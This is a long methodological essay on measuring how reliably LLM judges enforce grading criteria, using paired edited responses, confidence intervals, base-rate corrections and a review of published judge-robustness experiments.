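Chen and colleagues give a formal version of the test that also covers control edits. They treat a judge *J* as a function that takes a text *x* and a criterion *c* and returns a verdict, and write *y*\*(*x*, *c*) for the correct verdict. An edit *T* preserves the construct, meaning the thing the judge is supposed to measure, if *y*\*(*Tx*, *c*) = *y*\*(*x*, *c*). It changes the construct if the two correct verdicts differ. They then define two probabilities:

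- Invariance, *S*, is the probability that *J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*) when the edit preserves the construct.
- Sensitivity, *R*, is the probability that *J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*) when the edit changes it.

*S* and *R* differ from the detection rate, *D*, and the false alarm rate, *F*. *R* counts any change of verdict, in either direction, so a judge that got all 20 pairs backwards would have an *R* of 100% and a detection rate of zero. Likewise, a judge that fails every reference and every control edit has perfect invariance and a false alarm rate of 100%. A tester who reports *S* and *R* should therefore also report *D* and *F*.

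Chen and colleagues prove that neither *S* nor *R* limits the other. For any *s* and *r* between 0 and 1, they construct a judge that keeps its verdict with probability *s* after a harmless edit and changes it with probability *r* after a harmful one. This is possible because the two rules apply to different inputs. The judge is artificial, since it has to identify which kind of edit produced the text. The proof shows that stability doesn't guarantee sensitivity, but it leaves open whether the two go together in practice. They mostly didn't in the paper's experiment, where on average seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits and changed them after only 31.9% of harmful ones.

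A second proposition is that any symmetric summary of *S* and *R*, such as their average, gives two useless judges equal scores. One judge always returns the same verdict, so *S* = 1 and *R* = 0. The other changes its verdict after any edit, so *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both average 0.5. Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody should report *R* without *S*, and they treat a judge as uninterpretable if its *S* falls below a minimum fixed in advance.

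The same problem affects comparisons between judges, because a judge can usually trade sensitivity for invariance. If it gives scores out of ten, for example, moving the pass mark changes both. Suppose that, at every setting, judge A changes its verdict equally often after harmless and harmful edits, while judge B changes its verdict five percentage points less often after harmless edits than after harmful ones. A is useless and B is slightly useful, but if A is set to change its verdict after 90% of edits and B after only 10% of harmful ones, A appears nine times as sensitive. Comparing them at the same invariance avoids this error. At *S* = 90%, A changes its verdict after 10% of harmful edits and B after 15%.

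To make this comparison, the tester asks each judge for a score instead of a verdict, then applies a pass mark. Varying that mark produces a curve of *S* against *R* for each judge, even if its provider reveals nothing about how it works. A judge that returns only pass or fail gives a single point, and it can be compared fairly with another judge only if the two have about the same invariance.

### How many pairs a claim needs

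Twenty pairs give only a rough estimate of a judge's error rates. If a judge detects 15 of 20 violations, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from about 53% to 89%, so it may miss anywhere from one in nine such violations to almost half. A method for 95% intervals should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 20 passing examples, the interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 1% to 24%.

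With an observed proportion *p*, *n* items and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The more familiar formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), relies on the central limit theorem, which makes averages of large samples roughly normal. It works badly here. For one false alarm in 20, it gives a range from −5% to 15%. For 20 detections out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the detection rate is certain to be 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the formula's 95% intervals were too narrow even with 100 items, capturing the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

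*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail data with 15 to 100 items, based on simulations of many alternatives. For fewer than 100 items, it advises against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The paper's software reports no statistics below 15 items.

Often the tester wants to show that a judge's detection rate is above some minimum. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the judge would catch *n* violations in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29. The judge therefore has to catch 29 out of 29 for the tester to conclude, with 95% one-sided confidence, that the rate is above 90%. For a rate above 95%, it has to catch 59 out of 59. If the judge misses one violation, the tester needs 46 failing versions instead of 29 to show a rate above 90%.

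Small tests are especially misleading when someone runs many of them. A judge whose true detection rate is 80% will still catch at least 18 of 20 violations about 21% of the time. If a rubric has 30 criteria and the judge has that same true rate on each, about six will appear to reach 90% or better. Someone who keeps those six and rewrites the rest will have chosen them partly because of luck.

The easiest remedy is to retest the criteria that did well on a second set of 20 pairs. Only about 4% of criteria with a true rate of 80% would reach 18 out of 20 both times. Another remedy is to require a higher confidence level for each criterion. With the Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for simultaneous intervals, ten criteria need 99.5% confidence each to give 95% confidence in all ten together. This raises the number of consecutive detections required from 29 to 51. If someone rewrites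 the judge's prompt until it passes, the pass may also be due to luck, so the final prompt needs to be tested on pairs that weren't used in the rewriting.

Comparing two prompts requires less data if both are tested on the same pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each item, because this removes the variation caused by some items being harder than others. Suppose a new prompt raises detection from 15 to 18 out of 20 by catching four violations that the old one missed and missing one that it caught. The prompts' results differ on only those five failing versions. Five tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as four to one 37.5% of the time, so the improvement could easily be chance.

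### Several edits of one reference

A tester with only five references might make four failing versions of each, but the 20 versions aren't 20 independent pieces of evidence. If one summary mentions an earlier randomised trial, the judge may take this as support for a causal claim and miss the violations in all four failing versions of that summary for the same reason.

How much this matters depends on how closely the verdicts within each group agree. If they always agree, the 20 failing versions give only as much information as five independent ones. If the correlation between them is 0.5, they give as much as eight, by the usual survey sampling formula *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) for *n* versions in groups of size *m* with correlation *ρ*. A detection rate of 75% would then have an interval of roughly 41% to 93%. The false alarm rate is even less certain, because it is based on five references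 however many edits the tester makes. Wrongly failing one reference also makes all four of its pairs fail, which lowers the test pass rate by up to 20 points.

Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks. DROP asks many questions about each passage of text. Its standard error was 0.44 points when every question was treated as independent and 1.34 points after accounting for shared passages, an increase equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, the adjustment increased the standard error by only 10%.

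Chen and colleagues give each reference equal weight and calculate the interval by resampling whole references, which works reasonably well with their 243 base items. With 20 references, Arawjo's warning about the bootstrap would apply, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the adjusted standard errors Miller uses also give unreliable intervals on small datasets. For a small test, it is simpler to make one failing version of each reference and put the effort into finding more references.

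### What repeated calls add

Running the judge five times on each of the 20 failing versions doesn't produce 100 independent results. If the judge catches 75 of the 100, treating them as separate items gives an interval of 66% to 82%, which is far too narrow. If it gives the same answer every time, the extra calls add no information about its catch rate.

Repeated calls reduce one of two sources of uncertainty. Let *q* be the probability that the judge fails a particular failing version on a single call. The detection rate is the average of *q* over all the violations that the test is meant to represent. With *n* failing versions and *K* calls on each, the variance of the estimate is:

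[Var(*q*) + E(*q*(1 − *q*))/*K*] / *n*

More calls shrink only the second term, the randomness in the judge's answers. They don't change the first term, which comes from having tested these violations and not others. In an example Miller works through, with *q* spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second call reduces the variance by a third, four calls reduce it by half, and no number of calls can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of references halves the variance.

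A judge can also use repeated calls in normal use, by taking a majority vote. Whether this helps depends on how the detection rate varies across violations, as Liu (2026) explains in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*. Two judges could each detect 80% of violations for different reasons. If the first has an 80% chance of catching any given violation, a vote of three raises its detection rate to 89.6%. If the second always catches the same four-fifths of violations and always misses the rest, voting changes nothing. For a violation that a judge catches only 30% of the time, a vote of three lowers the detection rate to 21.6%.

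Two calls on each failing version are enough to distinguish these cases. Liu shows that a vote of three is certain to improve accuracy if the probability that exactly one of two calls is right is more than twice the probability that both are wrong. The first judge meets this condition (32% against 4%), and the second doesn't (0% against 20%). These percentages are true probabilities, which 20 pairs would estimate only roughly.

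Experiments on voting show why a stable verdict isn't necessarily correct. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single call matched the majority of 50 calls 86.6% of the time, and reaching a 95% match took 11 calls. But that majority may itself be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal document understanding, compared single calls with votes of three and found no clear gain in accuracy for three times the cost. One of its models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave the same answer all twelve times on every item in one condition, so voting couldn't have changed its answers there.

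Chen and colleagues predict that voting will raise *S* without raising *R*, but they haven't yet run that comparison. Replacing repeated calls with a panel of different models doesn't guarantee an improvement, because several judges may agree for the same wrong reason (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*). *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that a judge can become more stable across repeated calls but less stable across prompts, so rewording the prompt is a separate check.

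### When violations are rare

Half the texts in a paired test violate the criterion, because the tester made them that way. In real use the share may be far smaller, and this changes what a "fail" from the judge is worth. Here is what to expect from 1,000 responses if the judge detects 75% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of good responses:

| | 10% violate | 1% violate |
|---|---|---|
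| Violations | 100 | 10 |
| Violations the judge flags | 75 | 7.5 |
| Good responses the judge flags | 45 | 49.5 |
| Share of flagged responses that are violations | 62.5% | 13% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but when violations are rare, there are many more good responses it can wrongly flag. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% to bring the second column back to 62.5%. No small test can confirm a rate that low. Even showing that the rate is below 1%, with 95% one-sided confidence, would require the judge to pass 299 references without a mistake.

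Among the responses that the judge passes, about 2.8% are violations in the first column and about 0.3% in the second. The second figure is low mostly because there were few violations in that column to begin with.

### Estimating the true share of violations

The share of responses that the judge flags is a poor estimate of the share that violate the criterion. In the first column the judge flags 12% when the true figure is 10%, and in the second it flags 5.7% when the true figure is 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues note in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that a judge that passes everything produces a perfect pass rate, however many responses violate the criterion.

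Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978. If a share *π* of responses violate the criterion, the judge should flag a share *p* = *Dπ* + *F*(1 − *π*). Solving for *π* gives:

*π* = (*p* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

With *p* = 12%, this is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.75 − 0.05), which recovers the true 10%.

Rogan and Gladen's formula assumes that the judge detects violations and raises false alarms at the same rates in real use as in the test, but violations can be more common in one than in the other. The formula therefore suits a test in which half the texts are violations by design. Lee and colleagues show that some other corrections require violations to be equally common in both.

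But the first assumption is strong when the violations are artificial. Suppose the judge detects 75% of the edited violations but only 40% of real ones, its false alarm rate is 5% in both cases, and 10% of real responses violate the criterion. It will flag 8.5% of them, and the formula will return 5%, half the true figure. If instead the detection rate carries over but the false alarm rate on real responses is 10%, the formula will return about 16%.

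A judge's error rates can even depend on which model wrote the responses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the judge's raw verdicts. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33 points (95% interval: 19 to 49). The correction made the result worse because the judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma wrote them. *D* − *F* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by *D* − *F*, so a small value magnifies any error in the rates.

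Even if the assumption holds, 20 pairs give a very rough estimate. Its standard error is 6.4 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, with *D* = 75%, *F* = 5%, *π* = 10% and an unlimited supply of graded responses. About 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Testing 200 references, still with 20 failing versions, would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points. So when violations are rare, the tester should add references, which takes fairly little work because the extra ones don't need failing versions.

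*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include this uncertainty in a published result. Its classifier, which decided whether points from two reviewers were similar, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used those rates to correct its counts over 65,704 pairs. It calculated each interval by resampling the reviewed papers and the two error rates together 10,000 times. It states its assumption that the rates were constant throughout.

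At very low flag rates, the formula can give impossible estimates. If the judge flags 3% of responses and its false alarm rate is 5%, the estimate is −2.9%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes the same problem for medical tests. Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero, but this raises the average estimate. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found in simulations that the method, with this replacement, overestimated prevalence when the true value was 5% or less and the false alarm rate was 5% or more.

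*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure and flagged nothing in one batch. No formula can recover the true number of failures from a count of zero, so that result is not evidence that the batch had few failures.

A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the real responses. The tester measures how far the judge's flag rate is from the true rate in that sample, then adjusts the flag rate for all the responses by the same amount. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Arawjo extends it to common significance tests. The test pairs can't serve as the sample because they aren't a random sample of the real responses. The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating-scale data, tests on raw judge scores produced the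 most false findings when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect".

### Choosing the threshold

The detection rate a judge needs to enforce a criterion depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common violations are.

Let a missed violation cost *M* and a false alarm cost *A*. Compared with passing everything, using the judge saves *πDM* per response and costs (1 − *π*)*FA*. It is worthwhile if:

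*D*/*F* > (1 − *π*)*A* / *πM*

For the example judge, *D*/*F* is 15. If 10% of responses violate the criterion, the judge is worth using as long as a missed violation is more than 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% do, a miss has to be more than 6.6 times as bad. A criterion about dangerous drug doses would easily meet that threshold, while one about tone might not.

The same reasoning applies to the pass mark. Suppose a stricter mark raises detection from 75% to 95% and false alarms from 5% to 20%. If 10% of 1,000 responses violate the criterion, the stricter mark catches 20 more violations and adds 135 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 6.75 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% violate it, the stricter mark catches two more violations and adds about 149 false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than about 74 times as bad.

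The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. It wastes a few minutes if a person reviews each flagged summary, but does much more harm if the system deletes the summary or sends its author a warning.

The tester should set the minimum detection rate and maximum false alarm rate before running the test, then compare them with the ends of the intervals rather than the observed rates. The example judge caught 75% of the failing examples, but the interval goes down to 53%, so if the intended use requires 70%, the test hasn't shown that the judge meets that requirement. It hasn't shown that the judge falls short either, so the sensible next step is to test more pairs.

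### What the pairs leave open

A high pass rate is not evidence that the criterion is worth having. For example, a judge might get every pair right on the earlier requirement that an answer about prime numbers use two separate reasoning steps, even though that requirement makes no answer better.

The intervals also don't account for the difference between edited and real failures. They describe what would happen if the same tester made more pairs in the same way. If all 29 failing versions replace "were associated with" with a causal verb, then catching all 29 shows detection above 90% for violations of that form. More pairs of the same kind would narrow the interval without making it more relevant to other violations. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own test, saying that the items that survived their checks are not a sample of the cases a judge handles in use. Measuring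 how well the edits represent real failures requires real responses that people have labelled.

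## Experiments that edit the response or the criterion

A tester can run a paired test by editing the response and keeping the criterion, as in the nurse example, or by keeping the response and changing the criterion so that the correct verdict changes. Researchers have tried both on real LLM judges.

### Damaged answers, graded as a whole

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built FBI, an early large test of this kind, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They collected prompts for long-form writing, factual questions, instruction following and reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, answered the prompts and damaged its own answers in 22 ways, such as misspelling words, replacing a fact with its opposite, or miscopying a number from the question. Graduate students checked the edited answers and counted one as damaged only if it deserved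 a lower score than the original. This left 1,884 damaged answers, plus 516 with harmless changes, many of them paraphrases.

Five judges then graded the answers. When a judge graded one answer at a time, an error counted as caught if the judge gave the damaged answer a lower score than the original. With a simple prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, GPT-4-Turbo caught 51% of the damaged answers and Claude 3 Opus caught about 30%. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's catch rate for each of ten of the 22 kinds of damage, with that prompt and with one that added a grading rubric.

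| Edit | Simple prompt | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the text incoherent | 90% | 52% |
| Miscopies a number from the question | 83% | 77% |
| Adds a calculation error | 75% | 68% |
| Does more than the instruction asked | 62% | 78% |
| Does less than the instruction asked | 57% | 8% |
| Replaces a fact with its opposite | 53% | 35% |
| Changes a number in a factual answer | 41% | 23% |
| Removes an important fact | 36% | 1% |
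| Puts events or steps in the wrong order | 25% | 0% |
| Misspells words | 20% | 4% |
| *Harmless edits that affected the score* | *29%* | *4%* |

The last row suggests that the judge was at least as good at telling damage from harmless edits with the rubric as with the simple prompt. Over all 22 kinds of damage, the rubric lowered detection from 51% to 33%, but it also lowered the rate for harmless edits from 29% to 4%. The gap between the two rates was 22 points with the simple prompt and 29 with the rubric. The rubric had mainly made the judge more reluctant to change its score. Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude instead that the simpler prompts work better for grading single answers. The rubric prompt also used a scale of only 1 to 3, on which a few misspelled words may not lower the score by a whole point. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

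The harmless edits also showed that one judge's high detection rate was misleading. When Llama 3 70B received the original answer as a reference, it gave less than full marks to at least 95% of the damaged answers in every category, the best result overall, but also to 87% of the harmless versions.

Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged. To see how often this happened, the researchers had another model read the explanations for the errors that GPT-4-Turbo had apparently missed. Counting the errors this model found in the explanations as detected raised the detection rate only slightly.

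Most of these prompts asked about overall quality, so they don't directly show whether a judge can enforce one criterion. The prompts that named a single aspect to grade come closest to testing that. For factual answers, the aspect was hallucination, meaning made-up content, and GPT-4-Turbo detected 24% of the damaged answers when given a rubric for it. However, one of the six types of factual edit removes a fact, which isn't hallucination. Without those edits, the rate is 27%.

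*RubricRobustness* applies heavier damage to answers from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. The researchers reversed the meaning of statements, deleted parts at random, or added irrelevant text, and measured how the score fell as the damage increased. Reversals lowered the score sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. The researchers often had to add it to more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

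The weak response to padding may be due to the rubric rather than the judge. If no criterion prohibits irrelevant text, a judge that ignores it is applying the rubric correctly. The researchers recommend their method partly for checking what a rubric covers. In the 2024 test, where the extra material went beyond an explicit instruction, GPT-4-Turbo with a rubric caught it 78% of the time.

### A single criterion, with labels from people

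Chen and colleagues tested one criterion, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They used the 246 harmful and 96 harmless edits that remained after the human labelling described earlier. Seven judges graded the sentences, and the researchers compared them at pass marks where each judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits.

The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict. The last two columns divide the harmful edits into those that broadened a claim and those that made it more certain or emphatic.

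| Judge | Harmless edits | All harmful edits | Wider scope | Stronger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 56.1% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 9.4% | 44.7% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.2% | 40.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.2% | 30.9% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.4% | 24.5% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 2.1% | 16.8% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
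| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Average | 5.5% | 31.9% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected only 56% of the harmful edits. It was also inconsistent, giving the same grade only 41% of the time when it graded the same sentence again. Random changes of grade can look like detections, but they should be about as common after harmless edits, which changed its verdict only 8.3% of the time. Most of its detections must therefore be responses to the harmful edits.

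An edit widens the scope of a claim if, for example, it changes "some patients" to "all patients" or extends a result from one field to a neighbouring one. An edit strengthens the commitment if it deletes "may", drops the conditions under which an effect appeared, or adds a word such as "substantially". All seven judges caught scope edits more often than commitment edits, by 12.1 percentage points on average. The gap was 22 points for DeepSeek but only 0.3 for Llama.

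Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 33 points and said beforehand that anything under 10 would refute their hypothesis. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 5.2 to 18.9 points, so judges probably miss more strengthened claims, but the true difference could be below 10. When the researchers randomly reassigned the scope and commitment labels, a gap as large as the observed one almost never appeared (*p* < 0.002). The gap was 12.5 points on the 217 items where all three annotators agreed, so doubtful labels probably don't explain it.

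Length is a more serious alternative explanation, because the scope edits usually lengthened sentences and the commitment edits usually shortened them. The judges graded longer sentences slightly better, which should have made the scope edits harder to catch, so the researchers conclude that the 12.1-point gap is a lower bound. But the gap was 14.9 points among edits that lengthened the sentence and only 7.3 among those that shortened it. Whatever the cause, a tester shouldn't expect the same gap from a different mix of edits.

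The individual edits also don't divide neatly into two groups. On average, the judges caught 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, 44.5% of those that extended a claim to another field, and 29.9% of those that widened the population. They caught 37.9% of edits that deleted a condition, 23.5% of those that added an intensifier, and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge. Deleting a condition counts as strengthening a claim, but judges caught it more often than two of the four scope edits. After seeing the results, the researchers tried grouping the edits by whether they changed an explicit statement of scope or a word of certainty or degree. This grouping explained 50% of the variation between the seven kinds of edit, compared with 40% for the original grouping.

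The paper says that its results cover four domains, but it names only one, scientific claims, and doesn't report results for each domain. The results are best treated as evidence about one criterion. They don't settle the nurse example, because none of the seven edits changes a claim of association into a claim of causation. The abstract also claims that asking a model for accuracy makes it narrow the scope of its claims while stating them more strongly, but the body lists this as a prediction that the researchers haven't yet measured.

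Chen and colleagues also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured whether judges respond when the thing they are grading changes. Doddapaneni and colleagues had done so two years earlier, with harmless edits for comparison, but the newer paper doesn't cite them. The results were similar. In the earlier test, GPT-4-Turbo with a rubric caught 33% of the damage and kept its score the same after 96% of harmless edits. The averages in the 2026 paper were 32% and 94.5%. The figures are probably this close by coincidence, since the models, tasks and scales were all different, but in both tests the judges missed most of the damage and rarely changed their scores after harmless edits.

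The newer experiment improves on the older one by testing a defined criterion instead of general quality and by comparing judges at similar levels of invariance. Its annotators also didn't know which sentence had been edited. The students in 2024 saw the original and damaged answers with the differences highlighted, along with GPT-4-Turbo's explanation of why the edit did damage, which may have made them more likely to agree.

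### Reversing the criterion

A judge may fail an edited response because it reads worse. This may explain some of the violations the judges caught in these experiments, but it can't explain the ones they missed, since clumsier text should be easier to fail. Changing the criterion instead leaves the response unchanged, so a different verdict must be due to the criterion or chance.

The researchers behind *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tried both approaches on HealthBench with the same small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In their response experiment, Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it. The judge graded each separately, with these results for 493 pairs:

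| Verdict on the response written to pass | Verdict on the response written to fail | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 186 (37.7%) |
| Pass | Pass | 107 (21.7%) |
| Fail | Fail | 112 (22.7%) |
| Fail | Pass | 88 (17.8%) |

The test pass rate is 37.7%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The judge failed 60% of the responses written to fail and 41% of those written to pass. Some of these errors may have arisen because Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote each response from scratch instead of making a minimal edit. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but the judge still passed the response written to fail and failed the one written to pass in 88 pairs. That number is suspiciously high. Either the judge was close to guessing on many pairs, or some responses didn't match their labels.

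In their criterion experiment, described at the start, the verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma responses and 32.2% for LLaMA responses. As the aspirin example showed, an unchanged verdict can be right when the response doesn't address the point, and the detailed counts suggest that this may have been very common. Of the 832 Gemma responses whose verdict didn't change, the judge failed 824 under both criteria. For LLaMA, it failed 646 of 677 under both.

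A response that omits a piece of advice usually doesn't give the opposite advice either, so it usually fails both the original criterion and the reversed one. Such omissions would produce this pattern, since the judge had failed about nine in ten of the Gemma responses under the original criteria. Assuming that the reversal worked, the judge was certainly wrong only when it passed a response under both criteria. This happened for 8 Gemma responses (0.8%) and 31 LLaMA responses (3.1%).

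That doesn't show that the judge is reliable. In the response experiment, it wrongly failed 41% of the responses written to pass, so many of its double fails may also be errors. But the figures of 16.8% and 32.2% don't measure the share of cases in which the judge followed the criterion.

A strict negation would have avoided the ambiguity. Exactly one of "recommends aspirin" and "does not recommend aspirin" is true of any response, including one that never mentions aspirin. If the judge fails a response on both, it has made a mistake.

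Even a strict negation changes a criterion's wording as well as its meaning, and the wording alone may affect the verdict. The same researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the response. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88% for responses from four models, where guessing would give 50%. This must be partly because some criteria are so hard to meet that nearly every response fails them. But words such as "fail" and "not" were also more common in the criteria that the judge marked as failed. If a judge reacts to the word "not" itself, adding it could change the verdict for the wrong reason. The experiment therefore needs a control edit that rewords the criterion without changing its meaning.

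### Stricter, looser and reworded policies

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) included such a control. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely. The researchers took the records from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge, and rewrote the policy while keeping each record fixed.

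Some rewrites changed how strict the policy was. A strict policy might say "must not" and prohibit "any violation", while the lenient version would cover the same risks but say "should avoid" and prohibit only "clear and significant violations". Other rewrites kept the meaning but restructured sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared the originals and rewrites on six points, including the scope of the policy, its exceptions and the level of risk it allowed. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that all six were unchanged.

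Judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same prompt. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times to measure the rate of disagreement, then subtracted it from the rate at which verdicts changed after an equivalent rewrite. The table gives the results, with the rate of disagreement between repeated runs in the last column.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, strict to lenient | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Disagreement between identical runs |
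|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | −0.8% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Across the five judges, 515 verdicts changed from unsafe to safe when the policy became more lenient, and one changed the other way. This is strong evidence that the policy affected the verdicts. It is weaker evidence that the judges applied the policy correctly, because a judge that became more lenient overall in response to milder language would produce the same pattern. Showing that the right verdicts changed would require comparing them with human labels under each policy.

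Among the equivalent rewrites, moving the exceptions changed the most verdicts, or nearly the most, for three of the five judges. It changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, 6.4% of Claude's and 6.6% of Gemini's, beyond the disagreement between identical runs. Restructuring sentences changed more of Gemini's verdicts, 10.4%. Gemini also often returned output that the researchers' software couldn't read. Counting every unreadable verdict as changed raises Gemini's rate of changed verdicts from 7.6% to 26.6%.

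Weng and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the judges they tested follow a change in the standard but are also somewhat sensitive to how the standard is written. Even for Gemini, the least selective judge, real changes of policy affected verdicts more than four times as often as meaningless rewording did. For GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio is over fifty. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to both kinds of change "with comparable strength".

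The evidence of fragility is weaker still for GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model in the study. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did. The researchers still call it fragile because 31% of its verdict changes occurred on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. But that percentage includes changes due to chance, which would occur even in a judge insensitive to wording. It can also be high even when verdicts change no more often than they do on a rerun.

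The judges ranked differently under a second safety policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller models under the original policy and the least steady under the second. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge that is reliable on one criterion will be reliable on another, or that its results will hold after a rewrite of the criterion.

### Answer keys that contradict the judge

*Judging Against the Reference* used an answer key as the criterion. The researchers took questions from four datasets, gave each question a true key and a false key, and wrote one answer to match each key. The judge was given one of the keys and had to decide whether an answer agreed with it, so each answer was correct under one key and incorrect under the other.

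Changing both the answer and the key is a better design than changing only one, because a judge that follows a fixed habit can't score above 50% across the four combinations. A judge that ignores the key and always passes the true answer gets half of them right. So does a judge that passes everything, fails everything, or prefers the better-written answer.

The table gives the accuracy of five of the thirteen judges tested on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges did especially badly. The random keys came from other questions in the dataset and named the same general type of thing as the true key, such as a person or a place. The plausible keys were wrong answers that GPT-5 wrote for the question. Each cell gives accuracy with the true key first, then with the false one.

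| Judge | Random false key | Plausible false key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

Llama's accuracy was below 50% with the random keys, which means that it passed the answer that contradicted the key more often than the one that matched it. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched a false key, even though comparing the two required no knowledge of the subject.

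Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, lost more accuracy than the 7B version. Reasoning made a bigger difference, at least for Qwen3 30B, where the non-reasoning version lost 49 points on the random SciQ keys and the reasoning version lost 14. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

### Are the altered standards too strange?

One objection to these experiments is that nobody would use such standards in practice. In one example from *Judging Against the Reference*, a question about a goalkeeper had the key "Joyce John II", who wasn't a footballer. A human grader might also reject that key, or assume it was a typing error.

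The results partly support this objection. Llama lost 60 points on SciQ with random keys and 13 with plausible ones. On NQ-Open, a set of general knowledge questions, it lost 33 points with random keys and 3.5 with plausible ones. Much of the failure therefore comes from the strangeness of the random keys, or from their sharper conflict with what the judge learned in training. But some of the failure remained with plausible keys. GPT-4o still lost 22 points on SciQ, 13 on NQ-Open and between 8 and 11 on the other two datasets.

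The researchers argue that the cause is a conflict between the key and the judge's own knowledge. When they gave each judge a false key that matched its own wrong answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This rules out the explanation that any replacement key lowers accuracy. But the loss could still come from the strangeness of the other false keys rather than from conflict, because a judge's own answer will seem plausible to it. The same ambiguity affects another result, that judges lost more accuracy when the false key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. "Elizabeth II" conflicts more with a model's knowledge of goalkeepers than an unfamiliar name does, but it is also a stranger answer.

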